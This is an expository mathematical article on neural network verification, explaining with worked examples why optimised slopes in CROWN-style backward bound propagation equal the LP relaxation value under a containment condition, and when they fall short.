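# How optimised slopes in neural network bound propagation relate to the dual variables of the LP relaxation

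## What do backward linear bounds and the LP relaxation each compute?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs on every input in some region. The usual motive is robustness to small changes in the input. For example, an image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Testing checks only finitely many inputs, so it can't rule out every such change. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, must account for all of them at once.

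Two techniques are common for networks of ReLUs, the units that compute max(z, 0). One passes linear bounds backward through the network, from the output to the input. The other solves a linear program (LP), minimising a linear function of many variables under linear constraints. The backward method is fast and leaves the slopes of the lines it uses free. The LP is slower and usually tighter. The free slopes correspond to ratios of the LP's dual variables.

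### The problem and the triangle

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the task of a current verifier as proving that F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, meaning a set of inputs where each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. This holds exactly when the minimum of F over the box is positive. For a classifier, F can be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, point out that a linear property like this can be merged into the weights of the last layer, so it is enough to study networks with a single output.

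Finding that minimum exactly is NP-complete. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the smallest harmful change to within a factor of about ln n, for a network with n neurons, when the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the input. The paper also reports that Reluplex, an exact solver, can take a few hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

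Many verifiers therefore settle for a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be safe and the bound merely loose. The looser the bound, the more likely it is that a safe network will go unproved.

The looseness arises at the hidden neurons. Each one takes a pre-activation z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs a post-activation ẑ = max(z, 0). Suppose the verifier already has intermediate bounds l and u for the neuron, so that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and ẑ = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and ẑ = 0. Both kinds of neuron are called stable, and they are linear over the box. The looseness comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, because the graph of the ReLU has a corner inside the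 interval. The bounds l and u must be valid, but they need not be the true extremes of z, and in practice they are often too wide.

For an unstable neuron Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gave up the equation ẑ = max(z, 0) and kept three inequalities:

ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the plane of z and ẑ, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides follow the ReLU's graph, and the third is the chord that joins the graph's ends. The gap between the chord and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u − l), so wider intermediate bounds make the triangle looser. The inequalities also keep z between l and u. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, so *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang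 and colleagues, 2019) calls it the optimal relaxation of a single ReLU layer.

The layerwise LP minimises F over the input x and every z and ẑ in the network. Its constraints are the box, the linear equations that connect one layer to the next, the exact equations for stable neurons and a triangle for each unstable one. Any run of the network on an input in the box satisfies these constraints, so the LP's minimum, called the LP value below, cannot exceed the true minimum. It can be well below the true minimum because the LP lets each ẑ lie anywhere in its triangle, which admits points that no run of the network produces. Salman and colleagues stress that "optimal" refers to one nonlinear layer at a time, not to the network as a whole. The numbers l and u are constants in this LP, so solving it does not improve them.

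Solving the LP with triangles also takes time. It has no closed-form solution, as Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020) observe in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, whereas a relaxation with just one line below each neuron and one above does have one. On their larger networks, Weng and colleagues found their closed-form bounds 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods that solve LPs. The certified radii (the largest perturbations each method could prove harmless) differed by at most 35% and usually by around 10%.

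### One backward pass

Backward bound propagation keeps two lines for each unstable neuron:

αz ≤ ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α in [0, 1].

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line replaces the triangle's two lower sides and passes through the origin with a slope α that the user can choose.

The pass begins at the output, where F is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's post-activations, F = Σ Aⱼẑⱼ + d. The weight Aⱼ is the backward coefficient of neuron j, which at this stage is an output weight of the network. To bound F from below, the pass needs a lower bound on every term Aⱼẑⱼ. It replaces ẑⱼ with its lower line if Aⱼ is positive, and with its upper line if Aⱼ is negative, because the term is then smallest when ẑⱼ is largest. Stable neurons need no line, since ẑⱼ is exactly zⱼ or 0. The bound is then linear in that layer's pre-activations z.

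Each zⱼ is in turn a weighted sum of post-activations one layer further back. Substituting those sums and collecting terms gives a new set of coefficients. If sⱼ is the slope of the line that replaced ẑⱼ, and Wⱼᵢ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, the new coefficient of neuron i is Σⱼ AⱼsⱼWⱼᵢ. The constant d changes as well. It takes in the biases, and every use of an upper line lowers it by |Aⱼ|·uⱼ|lⱼ|/(uⱼ − lⱼ), which is the height of the chord at zero times the size of the coefficient. The signs of the new coefficients then decide which lines come in at this layer, and the process repeats until only the input is left:

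F(x) ≥ Σ Aᵢxᵢ + d for every x in the box.

Minimising a linear function A·x + d over a box doesn't require a solver, because the minimum occurs with each coordinate at its lower limit where Aᵢ is positive and at its upper limit where Aᵢ is negative. For a box of half-width ε around a point x₀, the minimum is A·x₀ + d − ε Σ|Aᵢ|. Similar formulas cover regions defined by other norms.

The lower line αz is valid for any slope α in [0, 1]. For z ≥ 0, the bound αz ≤ z = ẑ requires α ≤ 1. For z < 0, the bound αz ≤ 0 = ẑ requires α ≥ 0. Each neuron can therefore have its own slope, and the slopes can change from one pass to the next. Xu and colleagues call the slopes free variables that "do not affect correctness of the bounds", though a poor slope makes the bounds looser.

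The same check works for the LP. Every point of the triangle has ẑ at least as large as both 0 and z, hence at least as large as αz. All the inequalities in the backward pass therefore hold at every point that the LP admits, and the final number cannot exceed the LP value. With the same l and u in both methods, the order is always

backward bound ≤ LP value ≤ true minimum.

The backward pass has so far taken l and u as known, but it can also compute them. To bound a hidden pre-activation from below, the verifier treats it as the output and runs a backward pass from it. A pass on its negative gives the upper bound. The first hidden layer's pre-activations are linear functions of the input, so their bounds are exact. These bounds determine the first layer's lines, which are then used to bound the second layer, and so on to the output. For m layers of n neurons each, *Efficient Neural Network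 Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives a total time complexity of order m²n³. The slopes therefore affect both the pass for the output and the earlier passes, which determine how wide the triangles are.

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, chooses the slope α of the lower line αz to minimise the area between that line and the ReLU. This area is αl²/2 between l and 0, where the ReLU is flat, and (1 − α)u²/2 between 0 and u, where ẑ = z. The sum is linear in α, so α = 0 or α = 1 always minimises it, and CROWN uses slope 1 if u ≥ −l and slope 0 otherwise. Fast-Lin, the earlier method of Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l).

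Zhang and colleagues report that this choice gives average certified radii 19 to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's on two networks with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, and takes less than twice the computing time in most of the comparisons. But the area depends only on l and u, not on the weights that later layers apply to the neuron's output.

### Duality, and where the methods came from

Every LP has a companion, its dual, and a small case shows how the two relate. Take the problem of minimising p + 2q under the constraints p + q ≥ 3, q ≥ 1 and p ≥ 0. Multiply each constraint by a non-negative number, its multiplier or dual variable, and add up the results. If the left-hand sides add up to p + 2q, then the right-hand sides add up to a number that p + 2q can never fall below. The multipliers t, 2 − t and 1 − t qualify for any t between 0 and 1, and they prove p + 2q ≥ 2 + 2t. Every admissible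 choice gives a valid lower bound, and this fact is weak duality. The best choice here is t = 1, which proves p + 2q ≥ 4, and the point p = 2, q = 1 attains 4, so the bound cannot improve further. Strong duality is the theorem that the same thing happens in every LP with a finite minimum: some set of multipliers proves exactly that minimum. (Equations have multipliers too, and those may take either sign.)

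Weak duality is what makes the dual attractive to a verifier, which can stop at any admissible multipliers, good or bad, and still hold a correct bound. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, took this route. They started from Ehlers' triangle, which Ehlers himself had used inside an exact search to discard hopeless combinations of active and inactive ReLUs early. They then wrote down the dual of the resulting LP and found that its admissible points have the form of a backward pass through a slightly modified network, with one free number α in [0, 1] for each unstable neuron. In their work they set α to u/(u − l) and trained networks against the bound that came out. (In their notation the hat marks the pre-activation.)

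Fast-Lin and CROWN, both from 2018, reached much the same computation by bounding the ReLU with lines and substituting backward. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepPoly, which grew out of abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing what programs can do without running them. DeepPoly stores two numbers and two linear expressions for each neuron and, according to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), substitutes the lower or the upper expression depending on the sign of the coefficient. Its lower line could have any slope in [0, 1], but *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) reports that DeepPoly uses 0 or 1, whichever makes the area between the lines smaller, which is the same rule as CROWN's. Salman and colleagues brought these methods into one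 framework in 2019.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take one input x in [−1, 1] and the network

a = ReLU(x)

z₂ = 2a − x − 0.5

F = 0.6 + z₂ − ẑ₂, where ẑ₂ = ReLU(z₂).

A plain feedforward network cannot directly carry x or z₂ past a layer of ReLUs, but two additional neurons can do this. ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1 on the whole box, and ReLU(z₂ + 2) equals z₂ + 2 because z₂ never goes below −2. The next layer then subtracts the constants. Both neurons are always active and need no relaxation, so the calculation can omit them.

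Since 2·ReLU(x) − x = |x|, the second pre-activation is z₂ = |x| − 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The term z₂ − ReLU(z₂) equals z₂ when z₂ is negative and 0 otherwise, so F reaches its true minimum at x = 0, where it equals 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10. The property F > 0 is therefore true, and a good verifier should prove it.

CROWN starts with the first neuron. Its pre-activation is x, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the neuron is unstable. Since u = −l, the rule gives slope 1, and the lower line is a ≥ x. The upper line is a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

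Next come the bounds on z₂ = 2a − x − 0.5. The coefficient of a is +2, so a lower bound uses the lower line:

z₂ ≥ 2x − x − 0.5 = x − 0.5, which is −1.5 at x = −1.

An upper bound uses the upper line:

z₂ ≤ (x + 1) − x − 0.5 = 0.5.

In the second calculation the two occurrences of x cancel, and the result is exact. Interval arithmetic propagates ranges forward without tracking where they came from, so it would combine a in [0, 1] with x in [−1, 1] and get an upper bound of 2.5. The backward pass gives a loose lower bound of −1.5, although z₂ never drops below −0.5.

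With l = −1.5 and u = 0.5 the second neuron is unstable too, and now u < −l, so the rule gives slope 0. Its upper line is 0.5(z₂ + 1.5)/2 = 0.25z₂ + 0.375. These are all the lines the output pass can draw on:

| Neuron | Intermediate bounds | CROWN's slope | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first, pre-activation x | [−1, 1] | 1 | a ≥ x | a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 |
| second, pre-activation z₂ | [−1.5, 0.5] | 0 | ẑ₂ ≥ 0 | ẑ₂ ≤ 0.25z₂ + 0.375 |

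In F = 0.6 + z₂ − ẑ₂ the coefficient of ẑ₂ is −1, which selects the upper line:

F ≥ 0.6 + z₂ − 0.25z₂ − 0.375 = 0.75z₂ + 0.225.

Substituting z₂ = 2a − x − 0.5 gives

F ≥ 1.5a − 0.75x − 0.15.

The coefficient of a is now +1.5, which selects the lower line a ≥ x:

F ≥ 1.5x − 0.75x − 0.15 = 0.75x − 0.15.

Over the box, the linear lower bound is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −0.75 − 0.15 = −0.90. CROWN therefore gives F ≥ −0.90, which is correct but doesn't determine whether F is positive.

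At x = −1 the real network has a = 0, z₂ = 0.5 and F = 0.6, so the bound of −0.90 is too low by 1.5. This loss comes entirely from the first neuron's lower line, which allows a = −1, a value that no ReLU can output. The coefficient 1.5 turns this error of 1 into the loss of 1.5. The second neuron's upper line is exact at z₂ = 0.5, so it adds no loss. The bound does not use the second neuron's lower line, so the slope of that line has no effect on the result.

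Breaking the tie at the first neuron the other way does not tighten the output bound either. With slope 0 instead of 1, the lower bound on z₂ is −x − 0.5, whose minimum is again −1.5. The output bound becomes −0.75x − 0.15, whose minimum is again −0.90, now at x = 1. The slopes tie under the area criterion because, with l = −1 and u = 1, every slope from 0 to 1 leaves the same area of 1/2 between the line and the ReLU.

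The layerwise LP for this network, with the same intermediate bounds, minimises 0.6 + z₂ − ẑ₂ subject to

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and z₂ = 2a − x − 0.5

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

ẑ₂ ≥ 0, ẑ₂ ≥ z₂, ẑ₂ ≤ 0.25z₂ + 0.375.

The LP relaxation imposes both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x, which excludes the point x = −1, a = −1 that made CROWN's bound loose. By the ordering of the three quantities, the LP's value lies between −0.90 and 0.10. The backward pass uses only one lower line per neuron, but that line can have any slope between 0 and 1, the two slopes that CROWN's rule considers. The remaining question is how much of the gap from −0.90 to 0.10 optimising these slopes can close.

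## Why do the best slopes reach the LP value when intermediate bounds are fixed?

In the small network above, finding the best slope takes a few lines. Hold z₂ in [−1.5, 0.5]. Before CROWN put the line a ≥ x in place of a, the output pass had reached

F ≥ 1.5a − 0.75x − 0.15.

With a general lower line a ≥ αx this becomes

F ≥ (1.5α − 0.75)x − 0.15,

and the minimum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is −0.15 − |1.5α − 0.75|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give −0.90, as before. Slope 0.5 gives −0.15, and every other slope gives less, because only at 0.5 do the x terms cancel. (Fast-Lin's rule would also pick 0.5 here, since u/(u − l) = 1/2, but that is luck. The best slope is 0.5 because the coefficient of x is minus half the coefficient of a, and Fast-Lin's rule ignores both coefficients.)

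The LP can also be solved by hand. F is smallest when ẑ₂ is as large as its triangle allows, which is on the upper line, so F again equals 1.5a − 0.75x − 0.15. This is smallest when a is as small as possible, so a = max(0, x). Then F = 0.75x − 0.15 for x ≥ 0 and F = −0.75x − 0.15 for x ≤ 0. Both are smallest at x = 0, so the LP's solution is x = 0, a = 0, z₂ = −0.5 and ẑ₂ = 0.25, and its value is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.15.

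A single well-chosen slope therefore reaches the LP value. The true minimum, 0.10, also occurs at x = 0. It is 0.25 higher than the LP value because the second neuron's chord lies 0.25 above the ReLU at z₂ = −0.5. No choice of lower line can close this gap. A tighter interval for z₂ could, but it would change the LP.

In other networks too, the largest backward bound over all slopes in [0, 1] equals the LP value when l and u are fixed and meet one condition. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states this equality as Corollary 3.2.1. The corollary also covers LPs with extra constraints z ≥ 0 or z < 0, which a branch-and-bound search imposes on the neurons it splits. Each of these constraints has its own multiplier β. Without splits, there are no β's and only the slopes remain.

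The proof has two steps: no choice of slopes gives more than the LP value, and some choice gives exactly that much.

### A slope divides a coefficient between two multipliers

The first step already follows from the fact that the backward bound is at most the LP value. Proving it again with multipliers takes a little longer, but it shows where the slopes appear in the dual, which we need for the second step.

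Take one unstable neuron and write k for u/(u − l), the slope of its upper line. Give its three constraints non-negative multipliers: μ for ẑ ≥ 0, γ for ẑ ≥ z, and λ for ẑ ≤ k(z − l). Multiplying and adding gives

(μ + γ − λ)ẑ ≥ γz − λk(z − l).

The backward pass computes a lower bound on Aẑ, where A is the neuron's backward coefficient, so the multipliers must satisfy μ + γ − λ = A.

Suppose A is positive and take λ = 0. The coefficient A then divides between the two lower sides of the triangle. Setting γ = αA and μ = (1 − α)A turns the inequality into Aẑ ≥ αAz, which is exactly what the backward pass does when it uses a lower line of slope α. Read in the other direction,

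α = γ/(μ + γ).

Slope 0 puts the whole coefficient on ẑ ≥ 0, slope 1 puts it all on ẑ ≥ z, and a slope in between splits it between the two. If A is negative, setting μ = γ = 0 and λ = |A| gives Aẑ ≥ Ak(z − l), which is the bound from the upper line. The ratio for α is then 0/0, but this doesn't matter because the pass never uses the neuron's lower line.

The remaining multipliers follow from these. Substituting one layer into the next determines the multipliers for the equations that connect the layers, and minimising over the input box gives the multipliers for the limits on each coordinate. A complete backward pass therefore gives a complete admissible set of multipliers, and its final value is the corresponding bound. By weak duality, this bound can't exceed the LP value.

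Wang and colleagues give the conversion in both directions, writing −A as the dual quantity ν̂. For fixed lines, Salman and colleagues had earlier derived the same recursion from the dual and shown that it reproduces Wong and Kolter's algorithm.

In the running example, the certificate is short. The coefficient of ẑ₂ is −1, so λ = 1 for the second neuron. The first neuron has A = 1.5, which slope 0.5 splits into μ = γ = 0.75. Adding 0.75 times a ≥ 0 to 0.75 times a ≥ x gives 1.5a ≥ 0.75x. Substituting this into F ≥ 1.5a − 0.75x − 0.15 proves F ≥ −0.15 without using the limits on x.

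### Strong duality and its surplus

The second step starts from the best multipliers. The LP is feasible, since any real run of the network satisfies its constraints, and its minimum is finite. Strong duality therefore guarantees that some set of multipliers gives a bound equal to the LP value.

Wang and colleagues complete the proof by taking an optimal dual solution from an LP solver, setting α = γ/(μ + γ) at every unstable neuron, and using these slopes in the backward pass. The pass returns the optimal dual value, so the best slopes give a bound at least as tight as the LP's. By the first step, the bound can't be tighter, so the two are equal.

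This argument has an important gap. The condition μ + γ − λ = A does not require either λ = 0 or μ = γ = 0. With A = 1.5, the multipliers μ = γ = 0.75 and λ = 0 satisfy it, but so do μ = γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The second choice puts weight on both the upper and lower sides of the triangle, and no slope corresponds to it. When Wang and colleagues write out the dual, they exclude such choices by setting λ, up to a scale factor, to |A| where A is negative and to zero elsewhere. They do not show in the proof why the excluded choices could never be better.

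To see what they can do, let e be the surplus, the weight that a neuron places on both sides at once, and let r = γ/(μ + γ) be the ratio that would have been the slope. Compared with the ordinary backward step, the surplus subtracts e·q(z) from the bound, where

q(z) = k(z − l) − rz = (1 − r)·u(z − l)/(u − l) + r·|l|(u − z)/(u − l).

When l ≤ z ≤ u, both terms on the right are non-negative, so the surplus can only lower the bound. Outside that interval q can be negative, and then the surplus raises the bound. A surplus therefore uses the constraints z ≥ l and z ≤ u, which the triangle includes but a single lower or upper line does not.

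Whether these two constraints add anything depends on the rest of the LP. Suppose the relaxed earlier layers already imply l ≤ z ≤ u, meaning that z stays in this interval at every point that satisfies the box, the equations and the triangles of all layers before this one. We call this the containment condition. When it holds, q(z) is non-negative at all of these points. Removing the surplus then gives a linear function of z that is at least as large at each of them, so its minimum over them is also at least as large.

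The rest of the proof works backward from the last hidden layer. It removes every surplus in that layer and keeps the ratios r as slopes, which leaves the minimisation of a linear function over a relaxed network with one layer fewer. This is again an LP, so by strong duality it has new optimal multipliers. The proof then removes the surpluses in that network's last layer and continues in the same way to the input. None of these removals lowers the proven bound. At the end, every neuron uses either its lower sides or its upper side, and the multipliers describe a backward pass whose bound is at least the LP value.

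Duality also links the best slopes to the LP's solution, because at an optimum a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality there. A slope strictly between 0 and 1 needs both μ and γ to be positive, so ẑ = 0 and ẑ = z must both hold, which puts the neuron at the corner of the ReLU. The first neuron of the example is there, with x = 0 and a = 0. Away from that corner, a neuron with positive A and no surplus has slope 0 if z is negative in the LP's solution and slope 1 if z is positive. A surplus needs equality on both the upper line and a lower side, which happens only at the two outer corners of the triangle, where z = l or z = u.

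### What Theorem 4.1 adds

For ReLU networks on a box, the argument needs only the ordinary duality theorem for LPs. Theorem 4.1 of Salman and colleagues is more general. It allows any convex input region, including a round ball, and curved lower and upper functions, provided their slopes are bounded. Such problems are convex but not always linear, and strong duality does not hold for every convex problem.

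The textbook remedy is Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the inequality constraints strictly. Some verification problems have no such point. In one of Salman and colleagues' examples, a neuron has weight 0 and bias −1, so its pre-activation is always −1, but the verifier uses the loose bounds −1 and 1. The lower side and the chord meet at z = −1, so ẑ must be exactly 0 and cannot satisfy both inequalities strictly.

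The proof uses a perturbation argument instead of Slater's condition. If every constraint is shifted by a small amount, each layer's values can move only a limited distance, because the bounding functions have limited steepness. The minimum can therefore fall by no more than a constant times the total size of the shifts. This limit ensures that two convex sets can be separated by a hyperplane that is not vertical, and the hyperplane's coefficients give the optimal multipliers. The result holds whether the intermediate bounds are loose or tight.

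The theorem concerns a dual in which Salman and colleagues keep l ≤ z ≤ u as a restriction inside the inner minimisation, the part that minimises over the network's values for given multipliers. They show that under this restriction, putting weight on both sides of a relaxation is never useful, so the surplus disappears. But this dual has another freedom, because the weight m that a neuron passes back to its own pre-activation no longer has to be a slope times A.

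For a neuron with positive A, any m between 0 and A incurs no penalty, and m/A is then a slope in [0, 1]. A negative m incurs a penalty of |m|·|l|, and an m above A incurs (m − A)u, because the inner minimisation moves z to the end of its interval that gives the worst bound. An m outside [0, A] can be worth its penalty only if the interval carries information that the earlier layers lack. Theorem 4.1 by itself therefore shows only that the best multipliers reach the LP value. Showing that slopes in [0, 1] also reach it again requires the containment condition.

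### Eliminating the LP one layer at a time

The second proof needs no multipliers for the triangles and shows more directly why a single line can replace two. Fix a point that the relaxed earlier layers admit, so that every pre-activation zⱼ of the last hidden layer has a value, with lⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ uⱼ. Each ẑⱼ can now lie anywhere between max(0, zⱼ) and kⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ), whatever the other neurons do. To minimise Σ Aⱼẑⱼ + d, put ẑⱼ on the upper line where Aⱼ is negative, and on max(0, zⱼ) where it is not. The LP becomes

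minimise over z: Σ₊ Aⱼ max(0, zⱼ) + Σ₋ Aⱼkⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ) + d,

where Σ₊ runs over the neurons with Aⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ₋ over the others.

The max(0, z) terms make this nonlinear. But max(0, z) is the largest value of αz for α in [0, 1], reached at α = 1 when z is positive and at α = 0 when z is negative. Replacing each max(0, zⱼ) with the maximum of αⱼzⱼ gives a minimum over z of a maximum over α, in which the slopes α may depend on z.

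A backward pass has to do this in the opposite order, since it fixes its slopes first and only then meets the worst z. In general the order matters, and choosing first can only hurt. Here it doesn't matter. The expression is linear in z for fixed α and linear in α for fixed z, both range over closed, bounded, convex sets, and for such expressions von Neumann's minimax theorem gives

min over z of max over α = max over α of min over z.

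The example illustrates the theorem. If the slope may depend on x, the best choice is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, which gives the bound 0.75|x| − 0.15, with minimum −0.15. No slope chosen in advance is best for both signs. Slope 0.5 is too low for positive x and too high for negative x, but the minimum of its bound is also −0.15.

After the exchange, the inner problem minimises a linear function of z over the relaxed earlier layers, with the additional restriction l ≤ z ≤ u inherited from the triangles that have just disappeared. The containment condition enters here. If the earlier layers imply the restriction, it can go, and what remains is the layerwise LP of a network with one layer fewer. Its objective is precisely the linear function that one step of the backward pass produces. The same elimination then applies to that LP. At the input only a linear function on a box is left,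 and its minimum has the closed form that the backward pass uses. Each stage contributed a maximum over its own slopes, so in total

LP value = maximum over all slopes of the backward bound.

If the earlier layers do not imply the restriction, dropping it admits more points and may lower the minimum, so the equals sign has to be weakened to "at least".

In the most common setup the condition holds automatically. If the verifier computed l for a hidden neuron by a separate backward pass, with any slopes and the same earlier intermediate bounds that appear in the LP, then the first step of the proof shows that l is at most the smallest value z takes over the relaxed earlier layers. Applying the same reasoning to −z shows that u is at least the largest value. For the first hidden layer, any valid bounds already follow from the input box alone. In the running example the relaxed first layer keeps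 z₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, which lies within [−1.5, 0.5], so both methods had to give −0.15.

### With the lines fixed, CROWN already solves its own LP

The elimination is even shorter for a weaker LP than the layerwise one, which replaces each triangle with the single lower line and single upper line that a given CROWN pass uses. Then ẑ lies between αz and k(z − l), and the sign of A determines which of the two applies. There is no max(0, z) to rewrite and nothing to exchange, so the backward pass performs the minimisation exactly.

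Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Fastened CROWN*, before the equality for optimised slopes appeared in Beta-CROWN. In their Theorem 1, they show that CROWN's bound is the optimal value of the LP if the LP has exactly one linear bound on each side of every activation, CROWN uses the same lines, and both computations are self-consistent. Self-consistency means that the bounds of all neurons, including hidden ones, come from one common set of lines. The condition fails if, for example, two second-layer neurons use different lower lines for the same first-layer neuron.

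The original CROWN is self-consistent because its rule uses only l and u and gives each neuron one fixed pair of lines. Lyu and colleagues conclude that there is no need to run a computationally demanding LP solver in this setting. They also stress that self-consistency matters, because without it they observed CROWN and the LP giving different bounds even though both used the same lines.

The elimination suggests why, because the LP also contains the constraints l ≤ z ≤ u. If l came from a pass with the same lines, the relaxed earlier layers already imply its constraint, which is therefore redundant. If l came from a pass with other, more favourable lines, the lines in the LP may not imply the constraint, and the LP can then use it while the backward pass cannot. Self-consistency is therefore one way to satisfy the containment condition for an LP with fixed lines.

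The triangle constraints in the layerwise LP imply every bound that a hidden neuron's backward pass derives, whichever slopes that pass used. This matters because slopes tuned for the output will seldom match those used to compute the intermediate bounds.

Together, the equality theorem and Lyu and colleagues' result imply that optimising the slopes only improves the choice of lines. Under the stated conditions, the backward pass already computes the tightest bound that a given set of lines allows. In the example, CROWN's bound is −0.90 and the layerwise LP's is −0.15. This gap comes entirely from CROWN's choice of lines, and the best choice closes it. A particular optimiser may not find that choice, however. Wang and colleagues take only a few steps of gradient ascent, and stopping early can leave the bound below the LP value.

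### Why each objective needs its own slopes

The equality holds for one objective at a time. An LP solver handles each objective separately and generally reaches a different solution with different multipliers. Because the slopes are ratios of those multipliers, the best slopes for one objective need not be the best for another.

The first neuron of the running example shows the conflict. Suppose the next layer contained two neurons with pre-activations a and a − x, and the verifier computed a lower bound on each. With the lower line a ≥ αx, the bound on a is the minimum of αx over the box, which is −α. The bound on a − x is the minimum of (α − 1)x, which is −(1 − α). The exact minimum is 0 for both, but reaching it takes α = 0 for a and α = 1 for a − x. With a shared slope, the two bounds add up to −1, so at least one is −0.5 or lower. The LP gets 0 for both because its triangle enforces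 a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x together.

| Slope of the lower line a ≥ αx | Lower bound on a | Lower bound on a − x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| separate slopes, 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| layerwise LP | 0 | 0 |

For this reason, when Lyu and colleagues move from analysing CROWN to improving it, they drop the self-consistency requirement and let different neurons choose different lines for the same earlier neuron. The same applies to a classifier with several rival classes, where each difference of scores is a separate objective, and to the lower and upper bounds of a single neuron.

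A verifier that also optimises the bounds of hidden neurons can give each of these neurons its own set of slopes. For L layers of d neurons each, Wang and colleagues count on the order of L²d² free slopes in this case, which they judge can be too many to optimise efficiently. They therefore let the neurons of a layer share one set, which reduces the number to the order of L²d. The resulting bounds remain valid, but a shared set no longer guarantees each hidden neuron the value that its own LP would give.

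## When do optimised slopes fall short of the LP value?

The equality between the best slopes and the LP value depends on the containment condition, which requires the relaxed earlier layers to already keep every hidden pre-activation between its l and u. It also requires that the LP contain only the box, the layer equations and the triangles, that each objective have its own slopes, and that an optimiser find the best ones. Practical verifiers sometimes break these assumptions, usually to save time or to tighten intermediate bounds. The backward bound is still valid when they do, but it can be lower than the LP value for the same l and u.

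### Intermediate bounds that the relaxation does not imply

Take two separate neurons that compute the same function, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1], and let

z₂ = a − b and f = −ẑ₂, where ẑ₂ = ReLU(z₂).

Since a and b are always equal, z₂ and f are always 0. But the triangles do not force a and b to be equal. At x = 0 they allow each any value between 0 and 0.5, so z₂ can range from −0.5 to 0.5 in the relaxed network.

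Suppose a stronger method has given the verifier the bounds −0.1 ≤ z₂ ≤ 0.1. The upper line of the second-layer neuron is then ẑ₂ ≤ 0.5(z₂ + 0.1). Together with ẑ₂ ≥ z₂, it rules out any z₂ above 0.1, so ẑ₂ can be at most 0.1. The relaxed network reaches that value, for example at x = 0, a = 0.1 and b = 0, so the LP value is −0.1.

The backward pass uses only the upper line, because the coefficient of ẑ₂ is −1:

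f ≥ −0.5z₂ − 0.05 = −0.5a + 0.5b − 0.05.

It then replaces a with its upper line, 0.5x + 0.5, and b with a lower line αx:

f ≥ (0.5α − 0.25)x − 0.30.

The minimum over the box is −0.30 − |0.5α − 0.25|. This is largest at α = 0.5, where the bound is −0.30, so no slope gives a bound as high as −0.1.

In the LP's certificate, doubling the upper-line constraint gives −2ẑ₂ ≥ −z₂ − 0.1, and adding ẑ₂ ≥ z₂ cancels z₂ to give −ẑ₂ ≥ −0.1. The multipliers are λ = 2 on the upper side of the triangle and γ = 1 on a lower side, both for the same neuron. Slopes cannot express this surplus. It helps here because the relaxed first layer allows z₂ to exceed 0.1, and only the second-layer neuron's triangle rules that out.

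If the bounds on z₂ are ±h instead of ±0.1, the same calculation gives −0.25 − 0.5h for the best slopes and −h for the LP, as long as h is at most 0.5.

| Bounds on z₂ | LP value | Best slopes |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| ±0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| ±0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| ±0.01 | −0.01 | −0.255 |

The two methods agree at ±0.5, which is exactly the range that the relaxed first layer implies, and at any wider bounds. Below that the gap widens as the bounds improve. (At h = 0 the neuron counts as inactive and both methods give 0.)

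A tighter interval can make the backward bound worse. With −0.5 ≤ z₂ ≤ 0.3, the best slopes give −0.375. Raising the lower limit to −0.1 lowers the bound to −0.45, while the LP value stays at −0.3. The new chord is lower than the old one inside the interval, but it is steeper and lies above the old one for z₂ > 0.3, and the backward pass still includes values up to 0.5. Tightening the interval can't lower the LP value, because a smaller triangle only removes feasible points. Lyu and colleagues also observed that tighter lines sometimes led to looser bounds.

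Bounds of this kind must come from outside the triangle relaxation. A backward pass that used wider intervals for the earlier layers is harmless, because a wider interval gives a larger triangle, and any bound that holds on the larger triangle also holds on the smaller one. Mixed integer programming can produce such bounds because it adds integer variables that represent exactly whether each ReLU is active or inactive, which lets it capture the fact that a and b are equal. It would return 0 for z₂ if run to completion, and could return something like ±0.1 if stopped early.

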